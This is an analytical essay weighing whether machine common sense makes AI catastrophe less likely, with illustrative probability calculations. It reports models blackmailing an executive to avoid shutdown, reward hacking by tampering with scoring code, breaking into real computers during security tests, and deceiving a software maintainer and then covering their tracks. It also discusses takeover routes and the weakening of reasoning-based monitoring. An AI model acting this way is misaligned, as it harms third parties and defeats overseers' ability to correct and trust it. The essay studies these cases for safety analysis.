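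A system that shares our concepts could also deceive us in the way Grace described, by pretending to share our values until it is free to act. A sincere system would have the same understanding and give the same answers in training, so evidence that a model understands our values doesn't, on its own, favour either possibility.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), published ten months before his warning of September 2026, Hubinger wrote that most current language models were "pretty well aligned". He would probably have chosen what Claude 3 Opus would want after full reflection over what an average person would want. But he was still very worried about future systems. These views are consistent, and they mean that evidence of good behaviour by today's models would not change the minds of some of the people who are most concerned.

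Future systems may differ partly because their training has changed. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that language models seem human because they began by imitating human writing. Newer models then go through a second stage that rewards them for answers a computer can verify as correct. This stage is more like the training of AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess with moves that often baffled human experts, and it may pull models away from human ways of thinking.

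The same article also argues that human-like AI would not necessarily be safe. Humans have fought world wars and built nuclear weapons, often because each side feared what the other would do. An AI that shared human motives might compete with us for the same reasons.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

These arguments predict different behaviour from models, so cases in which a model clearly knew it was acting wrongly can help us judge between them. The best-known cases come from *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. Researchers gave 16 leading models, from several developers, control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model had a goal, such as serving American interests, and then read emails revealing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair.

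Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials. Explicit instructions not to use anybody's personal affairs as leverage made blackmail less common but didn't stop it.

The models' written reasoning makes ignorance an unlikely explanation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which the model observed that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and then went ahead because being shut down would end its ability to pursue its goal. The model already knew that people object to blackmail, so this is good evidence against the simplest version of the third premise.

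The blackmail result is much weaker evidence about how often models would do this in real life, because the researchers designed the scenario to leave few other options. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A model might also have treated the scenario as a story. In a variant that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested, it resorted to blackmail in 6.5% of the cases where it said the scenario was a test and 55.1% of those where it said the scenario was real. That difference makes it harder to dismiss the result as play-acting, although what a model writes about its beliefs may not be accurate.

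### Cheating that the model disowned

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes a second case, this one without a fictional story. Models cheated on programming tasks, for instance by tampering with the code that measured a program's speed instead of making the program faster. OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of attempts at one set of research tasks, where models could usually see how the scoring worked, and in under 1% of attempts at a larger set of mostly simpler software tasks.

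METR then asked o3 whether its approach was what the user had intended. All ten of its answers were no. So o3 could describe the right behaviour but still did something else when a high score was available.

One could object that a model that can answer a question afterwards may not have had the answer in mind at the time. People often realize they have been inconsiderate only when asked about it. If that is what happened, prompting a model to stop and think might help, and the failure would lie partly in how it used its understanding rather than in its motives. But supporters of the common-sense argument had in mind a system that considers what its user wants without being asked, as Marcus's sensible machine was supposed to do.

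The blackmailing models were protecting a goal that the researchers had assigned, while o3 was pursuing a high score, which training had rewarded. Neither motive looks like the alien purpose that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. In the examples Carlsmith reviewed, models that deceived people or resisted shutdown also did so mostly for purposes a person could recognize, such as completing a task or being helpful. By November 2025 he had not seen a worrying case of a model acting against people to pursue a truly strange long-term goal. This is mildly encouraging about alien motives, but recognizable motives can still lead to plenty of harm.

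### Break-ins during security tests

In 2026 models did real damage, and in these cases it is harder to tell misunderstanding from motive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during tests of hacking skills. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but they had mistakenly given it access to the open internet.

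This looks like a failure of understanding. Breaking into a simulated computer harms nobody, and a person given the same false information might have done the same. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Only 9.2 million of them showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look, and most of the others gave Claude no opportunity to do anything similar, so the result is less reassuring than the total suggests.

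A fifth incident is harder to excuse. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the model connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), and its actions affected real people and organizations. The institute ran the model without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its public models, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary users.

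Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to poor operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The willingness to do harm is plainly a failure of motive. Motivated reasoning is more complicated, because a motive produces the misunderstanding. A driver who badly wants a parking space may persuade himself that the no-parking sign applies only at weekends. His false belief is sincere, but a better understanding of road signs wouldn't prevent it.

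A system with the wrong motives may fail to understand us just when understanding would interfere with its goals. Critics of the common-sense argument rarely mention this problem. They usually grant that a very capable system would understand us and deny that it would care.

Advanced models also still misunderstand instructions sometimes. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. This is at least a partial counterexample to Pinker's view that a brilliant machine wouldn't plausibly make simple mistakes about what people mean, although the tasks were difficult and the instructions subtle.

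### Teaching reasons

If models can know what is right and do otherwise, the optimists' remaining hope is that understanding makes good motives easier to train. *Teaching Claude Why* tests this most directly. Kutasov and colleagues mainly used older Claude models, whose training text was written before Anthropic published its blackmail scenario, so they couldn't have read about it. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. The amount of training is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

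| Extra training | Amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first two kinds of examples show the same good behaviour, but adding the reasons for it made them far more effective. The last row is the most surprising, because the AI in those examples faces no temptation itself. Instead, it gives thoughtful advice to a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. Training on these examples made the model behave better when it faced such a dilemma itself, with less than a twentieth of the training data.

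The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, only slightly lower than with no extra training.

The model presumably already knew that blackmail is wrong, since Claude models had recognized this while resorting to it. The explanations may have changed what the model cared about. Or they may have taught it why the rule applied to an AI with an important goal and a deadline. In that case, the blackmail was partly a failure of understanding, though a much deeper one than mistaking what somebody meant. The experiment can't distinguish these two possibilities. Either way, it supports the optimists' more careful claim, because training on reasons can only work if the system understands them.

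Kutasov and colleagues have a further explanation for the original misconduct. Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations and didn't carry over well to situations where the model could act. Given an unfamiliar dramatic scenario, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a story and done what an AI in such a story usually does. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this account.

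If science fiction was part of the problem, better fiction might help. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on invented stories about admirable AIs, together with documents about the constitution, and the blackmail rate in one experiment fell from 65% to 19%. Some of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and they weren't about blackmail. The improvement also survived later training by reward, so a company would have less reason to worry about undoing it.

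Oddly, after this training, the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", as did even the later Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn what Claude's values are supposed to be without fully treating them as its own. An experiment is unlikely to show the gap between knowing values and caring about them much more clearly, although a model's description of its own beliefs is uncertain evidence of what drives its behaviour.

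### How far the lessons carry

The value of this training depends on whether good behaviour extends to situations that nobody trained for. Training on examples close to the test lowered the misconduct rate in the three scenarios but did not improve results on a separate, broader set of checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such examples, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. A company that looked only at the blackmail test would have wrongly concluded that the training had fixed a problem it had mostly hidden. Training on advice to users produced better results on the broader checks.

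According to Anthropic's summary of the work, quoted by skybrian in *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. These scores are weak evidence of safe behaviour, because later models may have seen Anthropic's published scenario in training, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists undetected awareness of testing as one limitation of its safety case. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would choose to do something catastrophic.

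Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a more pessimistic view seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts conflict less than they first seem to. Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching examples generalizes poorly and that teaching principles generalizes further, in experiments on small and medium-sized models with a limited set of tests. Lindsey was describing how such training usually turns out in practice, after a year of real incidents. If both are right, teaching principles works better than teaching examples but still isn't reliable.

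Lindsey also reports a change that will make future evidence harder to interpret. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The blackmail experiments were informative largely because the models wrote that they knew what they were doing. If a future model misbehaves without writing anything, researchers will have to examine its internal activity to find out whether it misunderstood or didn't care. Lindsey's team is now working on this.

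### METR's reason for thinking the risk is low

Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It argued, among other things, that the models probably can't do much harm in secret, and that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right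 to veto publication, although METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions stayed the same.

This judgement gives the common-sense argument very little support. If understanding reliably led to safe behaviour, the models' grasp of human wishes would be a good reason to expect no catastrophe, and METR could have relied on it. Instead, METR was reassured by the models' limits, which is closer to the missing-understanding argument. Those limits were much broader than a poor grasp of the physical world, but the reassurance they give is also temporary.

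The limits on what AI models can do may not last long. In June, METR thought Mythos 5 probably could not automate frontier AI research projects that take several weeks. By November, it had reviewed another part of Anthropic's report, with access to much more of the company's private data. In that review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

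## Working out how far the argument should move a probability

A better understanding of the physical world would remove one of the limits that METR found reassuring. Common sense might therefore make a machine less likely to do harm by mistake but more capable of doing harm, and an estimate of how far the argument should move the probability of catastrophe has to include both effects.

The gain in capability is already visible in robotics. According to the research summary in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, Meta trained its video model, V-JEPA 2, on less than 62 hours of extra footage of robots, and the model could then plan how a robot arm should pick up an object and put it where a picture showed it. This worked in two laboratories whose robots had supplied none of the footage. It is a small advance toward the system that Carlsmith's first step requires, one that can predict the results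 of its own plans.

### LeCun's two arguments

LeCun is the best-known supporter of the missing-understanding argument, that AI is not dangerous yet because it doesn't understand the physical world. When the Wall Street Journal asked him in 2024 whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S.", according to TechSpot. He rated language models below a house cat and said they lacked lasting memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world.

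LeCun argues that language models learn from the wrong material. Brodsky, in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, reports a comparison LeCun made in early 2025. A person would need half a million years to read the text used to train a large language model, while a four-year-old has taken in a similar amount of data through the eyes in only about 16,000 waking hours. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. At Davos in January 2026, he said that language models had succeeded "because language is easy" (Fortune, 2026). He said that the real world was harder, and that this was why nobody had a domestic robot.

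He left Meta to work on the problem. His company, AMI Labs, reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). It is building world models that learn from video and other kinds of data, with the same general design as V-JEPA. He called the industry's bet that language models will reach human level "complete BS" in a talk at Brown University (2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Brodsky that AI had used world models since the 1950s and that recommending them was about as novel as suggesting that mathematics might be useful in physics.

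LeCun's view of the danger has hardly changed. He isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). Later that month, in Seoul, he said that language models still do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

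He also said on that visit that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software development, it only reproduces what people already know, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (Park, 2026). The exception for software is especially worrying because a system that is good at software development can break into computers and help to build its successor.

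Arguments based on AI's current weaknesses can also go out of date quickly. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary technician, and concluded that there was plenty of time to solve alignment. A year later, Anthropic had models that METR thought had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

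LeCun's second argument doesn't depend on AI staying weak. He thinks developers can make powerful AI safe by giving it objectives and built-in guardrails, and he compares the risk to that of flying, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. In Seoul he added that AI improves gradually, in many fields, so no system could suddenly appear and rule over people. World models would help the guardrails work, because a rule against hurting people is useful only if the machine can predict which actions would hurt someone. Like Marcus, LeCun wants AI to have both understanding and a built-in motive.

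The comparison with flying is less convincing. Aircraft became safe partly because engineers studied crashes, but people may not get the chance to study a successful AI takeover. LeCun also told Forlini that the sandboxes (closed test environments) from which AI agents had recently escaped were "leaky and horribly designed", and he calls the escapes "totally preventable". He may be right, but if he is, leading AI companies failed to prevent avoidable escapes and are not yet working to the standards of aircraft makers.

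### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician in Sweden, answered the missing-understanding argument in *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument* (Häggström, 2021). The "common sense argument" in his title is the claim that AI's silly mistakes show that AGI is far away. In one famous example, a camera meant to follow the ball in a football match kept following a linesman's bald head.

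Häggström objects that people tend to use "common sense" to mean whatever humans still do better than AI. Humans will still do something better until somebody builds AGI, so critics will be able to cite AI's lack of common sense until then.

If critics are certain to find an embarrassing mistake whether AGI is two years away or fifty, finding one has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of when AGI will arrive. But the number of failures, and how fast they disappear, can still be informative. If robots had been equally bad at stacking bowls for thirty years, that would be some reason to expect slow progress.

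Häggström's other objection is more damaging because it also applies to the first premise of the common-sense argument. He doubts that a system would need all of human common sense to take power. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. An AI system became better at it than any human, apparently without learning that a box pushed into a corner stays there forever, which every human player soon notices. Häggström knew of no clear argument that a bigger task, such as taking over the world, must be different.

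A Sokoban program can practise on thousands of puzzles with fixed rules, while a system trying to overpower humanity would face opponents who change their behaviour, and it might get only one attempt. So Sokoban is weak evidence that a takeover without common sense is feasible. But it does show that a program can be very good at a task without having the insights people would consider basic to it.

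More than a year before ChatGPT came out, Häggström suggested asking which abilities a system would need to seize power. He thought language was a likely candidate, since people exert much of their control over the world by talking and writing.

### Hacking, persuasion and physical work

Breaking into computers requires no intuitive physics. ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their AI agents had hacked other organizations during tests. More than 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026).

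Persuasion doesn't require it either. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, an agent running on Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a real software project, invented online identities and pressed one maintainer to approve harmful code. When the maintainer challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The attempt failed, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. The test is evidence that models will try to manipulate people, but not that they are good at it.

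Experts disagree about what caused these incidents. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, takes a similar view and worries more about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, points out that several developers have the same problem despite having billions of dollars at stake in fixing it. The UK results give Hobbhahn some support, because in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions though they could have completed the task as intended.

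Suppose LeCun is right about the Hugging Face agents. Nobody at OpenAI wanted them to attack another company, and a sensible person taking the same test would have realized that. If the agents didn't realize it, the attack counts against the argument that AI without common sense is harmless. If they did realize it and carried on, it weakens the argument that common sense makes AI safe.

OpenAI's own explanation favours the second possibility, because none of the four patterns it blamed is a failure to understand what people wanted. Muncaster lists them as cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals.

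These incidents fell far short of a catastrophe, and some routes to one require physical skill. To kill everybody, a system would need weapons that work outside a computer, and if it were to survive afterwards, it would also need something other than people to repair its power stations. Today's robots struggle to pick up a bowl and are nowhere near able to repair a power station.

Taking control of humanity may require less understanding of the physical world than causing its extinction. The head of a building firm doesn't have to know how to lay bricks, because the firm employs people who do. An AI system might likewise use stolen money and persuasion to get people to do its physical work. So a poor grasp of the physical world is a better reason to doubt that AI will soon cause human extinction than to doubt that it could permanently take control.

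### Reassured either way

Some people are reassured that AI lacks common sense and would also be reassured if AI acquired it. But having common sense and lacking it cannot both be reasons to lower the estimated probability of the same outcome by the same deadline.

Take the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2050. Suppose someone puts the probability at 10%, gives a 60% chance that AI will have human-like common sense by 2035, and says that this would lower her estimate to 6%. Her estimate without common sense, x, must satisfy

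0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × x = 10%

so x is 16%. If common sense would reassure her, its absence has to worry her.

If she insists that its absence would also lower her estimate, say to 4%, she should lower the estimate now, from 10% to 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 4% = 5.2%, without waiting to find out whether it is present.

LeCun easily passes this test because he regards extinction as extremely unlikely whether or not machines understand the world. His two arguments explain why his estimate is low in each case. It would be a mistake to start from 10% and use both arguments to lower it.

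The same formula shows why machine common sense should barely change the estimates of many pessimists, who already expect it. If the woman in the example gave common sense a 90% chance instead of 60%, and still said it would lower her estimate of catastrophe to 6%, her estimate without common sense would have to be 46%, which few people believe. Someone who is already confident that powerful AI will have common sense has included it in her estimate.

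### Risk by 2030 and risk by 2100

The two optimistic arguments fit together much better when they apply to different parts of the estimate. A catastrophe of the kind they concern requires AI capable of overpowering humanity, so

P(catastrophe by a date) = P(such AI exists by then) × P(catastrophe by then | such AI exists)

where catastrophe means human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The missing-understanding argument lowers the first factor, at least for early dates. The common-sense argument lowers the second.

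Suppose an optimist learns that AI systems have begun to understand the physical world as well as people do. She now expects powerful AI much sooner, but also considers it less likely to cause a catastrophe. These illustrative numbers show the effect on her estimates:

| | Such AI exists | Catastrophe if it exists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, before the news | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| By 2030, after the news | 50% | 3% | 1.5% |
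| By 2100, before the news | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| By 2100, after the news | 90% | 3% | 2.7% |

The same news triples her estimate for 2030 and cuts her estimate for 2100 by two fifths. These changes are consistent, since her 2030 estimate was low mainly because she didn't expect powerful AI to exist by then.

So the missing-understanding argument is reasonable support for a low estimate by 2030 but poor support for one by 2100. Anyone who uses it for 2100 has to believe that machines will still lack the relevant understanding then. LeCun in particular should not believe that, since he has raised a billion dollars to build machines that have it, so his long-term optimism depends almost entirely on his second argument.

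### From 10% to 9.1%

The size of the change depends on how much of the risk comes from misunderstanding, how much of that part common sense would remove, and how much the added capability would increase the remaining risk. Nobody has measured any of these, so the values here are illustrative.

Start with a 10% chance that AI without common sense causes human extinction or permanent loss of control. Suppose misunderstanding accounts for 30% of that, or 3 percentage points, and common sense would remove 80% of those. That takes away 2.4 points:

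10% × (1 − 0.3 × 0.8) = 7.6%

Now suppose that the understanding which prevents those mistakes also makes the system more capable, and that this raises the remaining risk by a fifth:

7.6% × 1.2 ≈ 9.1%

The whole argument moved the estimate by less than one percentage point, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 0.9. If capability raised the remaining risk by more than about 32%, common sense would make a catastrophe more likely overall.

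A person who starts at 0.1% would fall to 0.076% and then return to about 0.091%. For someone who starts at 90%, the same multiplication gives 68% and then 82%. That fall is probably too large, because the calculation assumes humanity is safe whenever common sense prevents a fatal misunderstanding. Someone that pessimistic presumably thinks something else would often kill us instead.

To allow for this, suppose she gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving misunderstandings and a 20% chance of surviving everything else. The chance of surviving both is then 10%, which matches her 90% estimate of catastrophe. If common sense raised the 50% to 87%, that chance would be 0.87 × 0.20 ≈ 17%, so her estimate would fall only to about 83%. Increasing the remaining dangers by a fifth would bring it back up to about 88%. For estimates of 10% or below, this correction hardly matters.

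The result is much more sensitive to some changes in the inputs than to others:

| Share of risk from misunderstanding | Part of that removed | Increase in remaining risk | New estimate, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 20% | 9.1% |
| 30% | 80% | none | 7.6% |
| 30% | 80% | 100% | 15.2% |
| 30% | 40% | 20% | 10.6% |
| 60% | 80% | 20% | 6.2% |
| 60% | 100% | none | 4.0% |
| 1% | 80% | 20% | 11.9% |

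Optimists and pessimists would disagree most about the first column. They would disagree less about the second, because they largely agree that a very capable system would understand what people mean. But someone whose main fear is Marcus's version of the paperclip story might attribute 60% of the risk to misunderstanding. If that share is instead 1%, Barnett's rough figure for Yudkowsky and his colleagues, common sense removes almost none of the risk, and the added capability raises the estimate to nearly 12%.

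The first column also limits how far the argument can lower an estimate. Even if common sense prevented every misunderstanding and added no capability, it could lower an estimate from 10% to 1% only for someone who attributed at least 90% of the risk to misunderstanding.

The third column is also disputed, but for a different reason. An optimist who thinks AI is harmless because it can't handle the physical world should expect a large increase in risk once it can. A pessimist who expects an attack through computers and persuasion should expect a smaller increase. On this input, such an optimist therefore has more reason to be alarmed by progress.

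None of this includes the optimists' best claim, that understanding makes good motives easier to train. Suppose 3 of the 10 points come from misunderstanding, 5 from AI with bad motives and 2 from people who use AI to do harm. Common sense reduces the 3 to 0.6. Suppose easier training also reduces the 5 by a quarter, to 3.75. The 2 from misuse don't change, so the total is 6.35%. Raising that by a fifth to account for capability gives about 7.6%.

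In this version, the training claim lowers the final estimate by 1.5 points, compared with about 0.9 for the original argument. An optimist would therefore do better to focus on how far training on reasons, as in *Teaching Claude Why*, carries over to more powerful systems, rather than on whether a clever machine would misread an instruction.

### Common mistakes

People often count the same consideration more than once. Someone who starts at 10% might cut his estimate by a fifth because robots drop bowls, by another fifth because METR thinks today's models are too limited to cause a catastrophe, and by another because LeCun says AI isn't smart enough. He ends up at 5.1%. But all three reasons largely reflect the weakness of present systems, and a single discount would leave him at 8%. Even that is too low if he already allowed for this weakness when he judged how soon powerful AI would arrive.

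It is easy to make the same mistake with the common-sense argument. Someone who lowers their probability of catastrophe once because AI understands instructions, again because it answers moral questions well, and again because it knows what people value may be counting one ability three times.

Treating a benchmark score as evidence about motives is also a mistake. Suppose a new model gets 95% on a test of what people want. If a sincere model and a deceptive one are equally likely to get that score, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the score is no evidence of which kind of model it is. Similarly, a stranger who passes an exam on what pensioners worry about has not shown that he can be trusted with their savings.

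A high score on a test of intuitive physics suggests that the system can do more, which is a reason to increase the values in the third column of the table. Evidence about motives has to come from situations where a model could gain something by doing what people don't want, such as the programming tasks on which o3 cheated.
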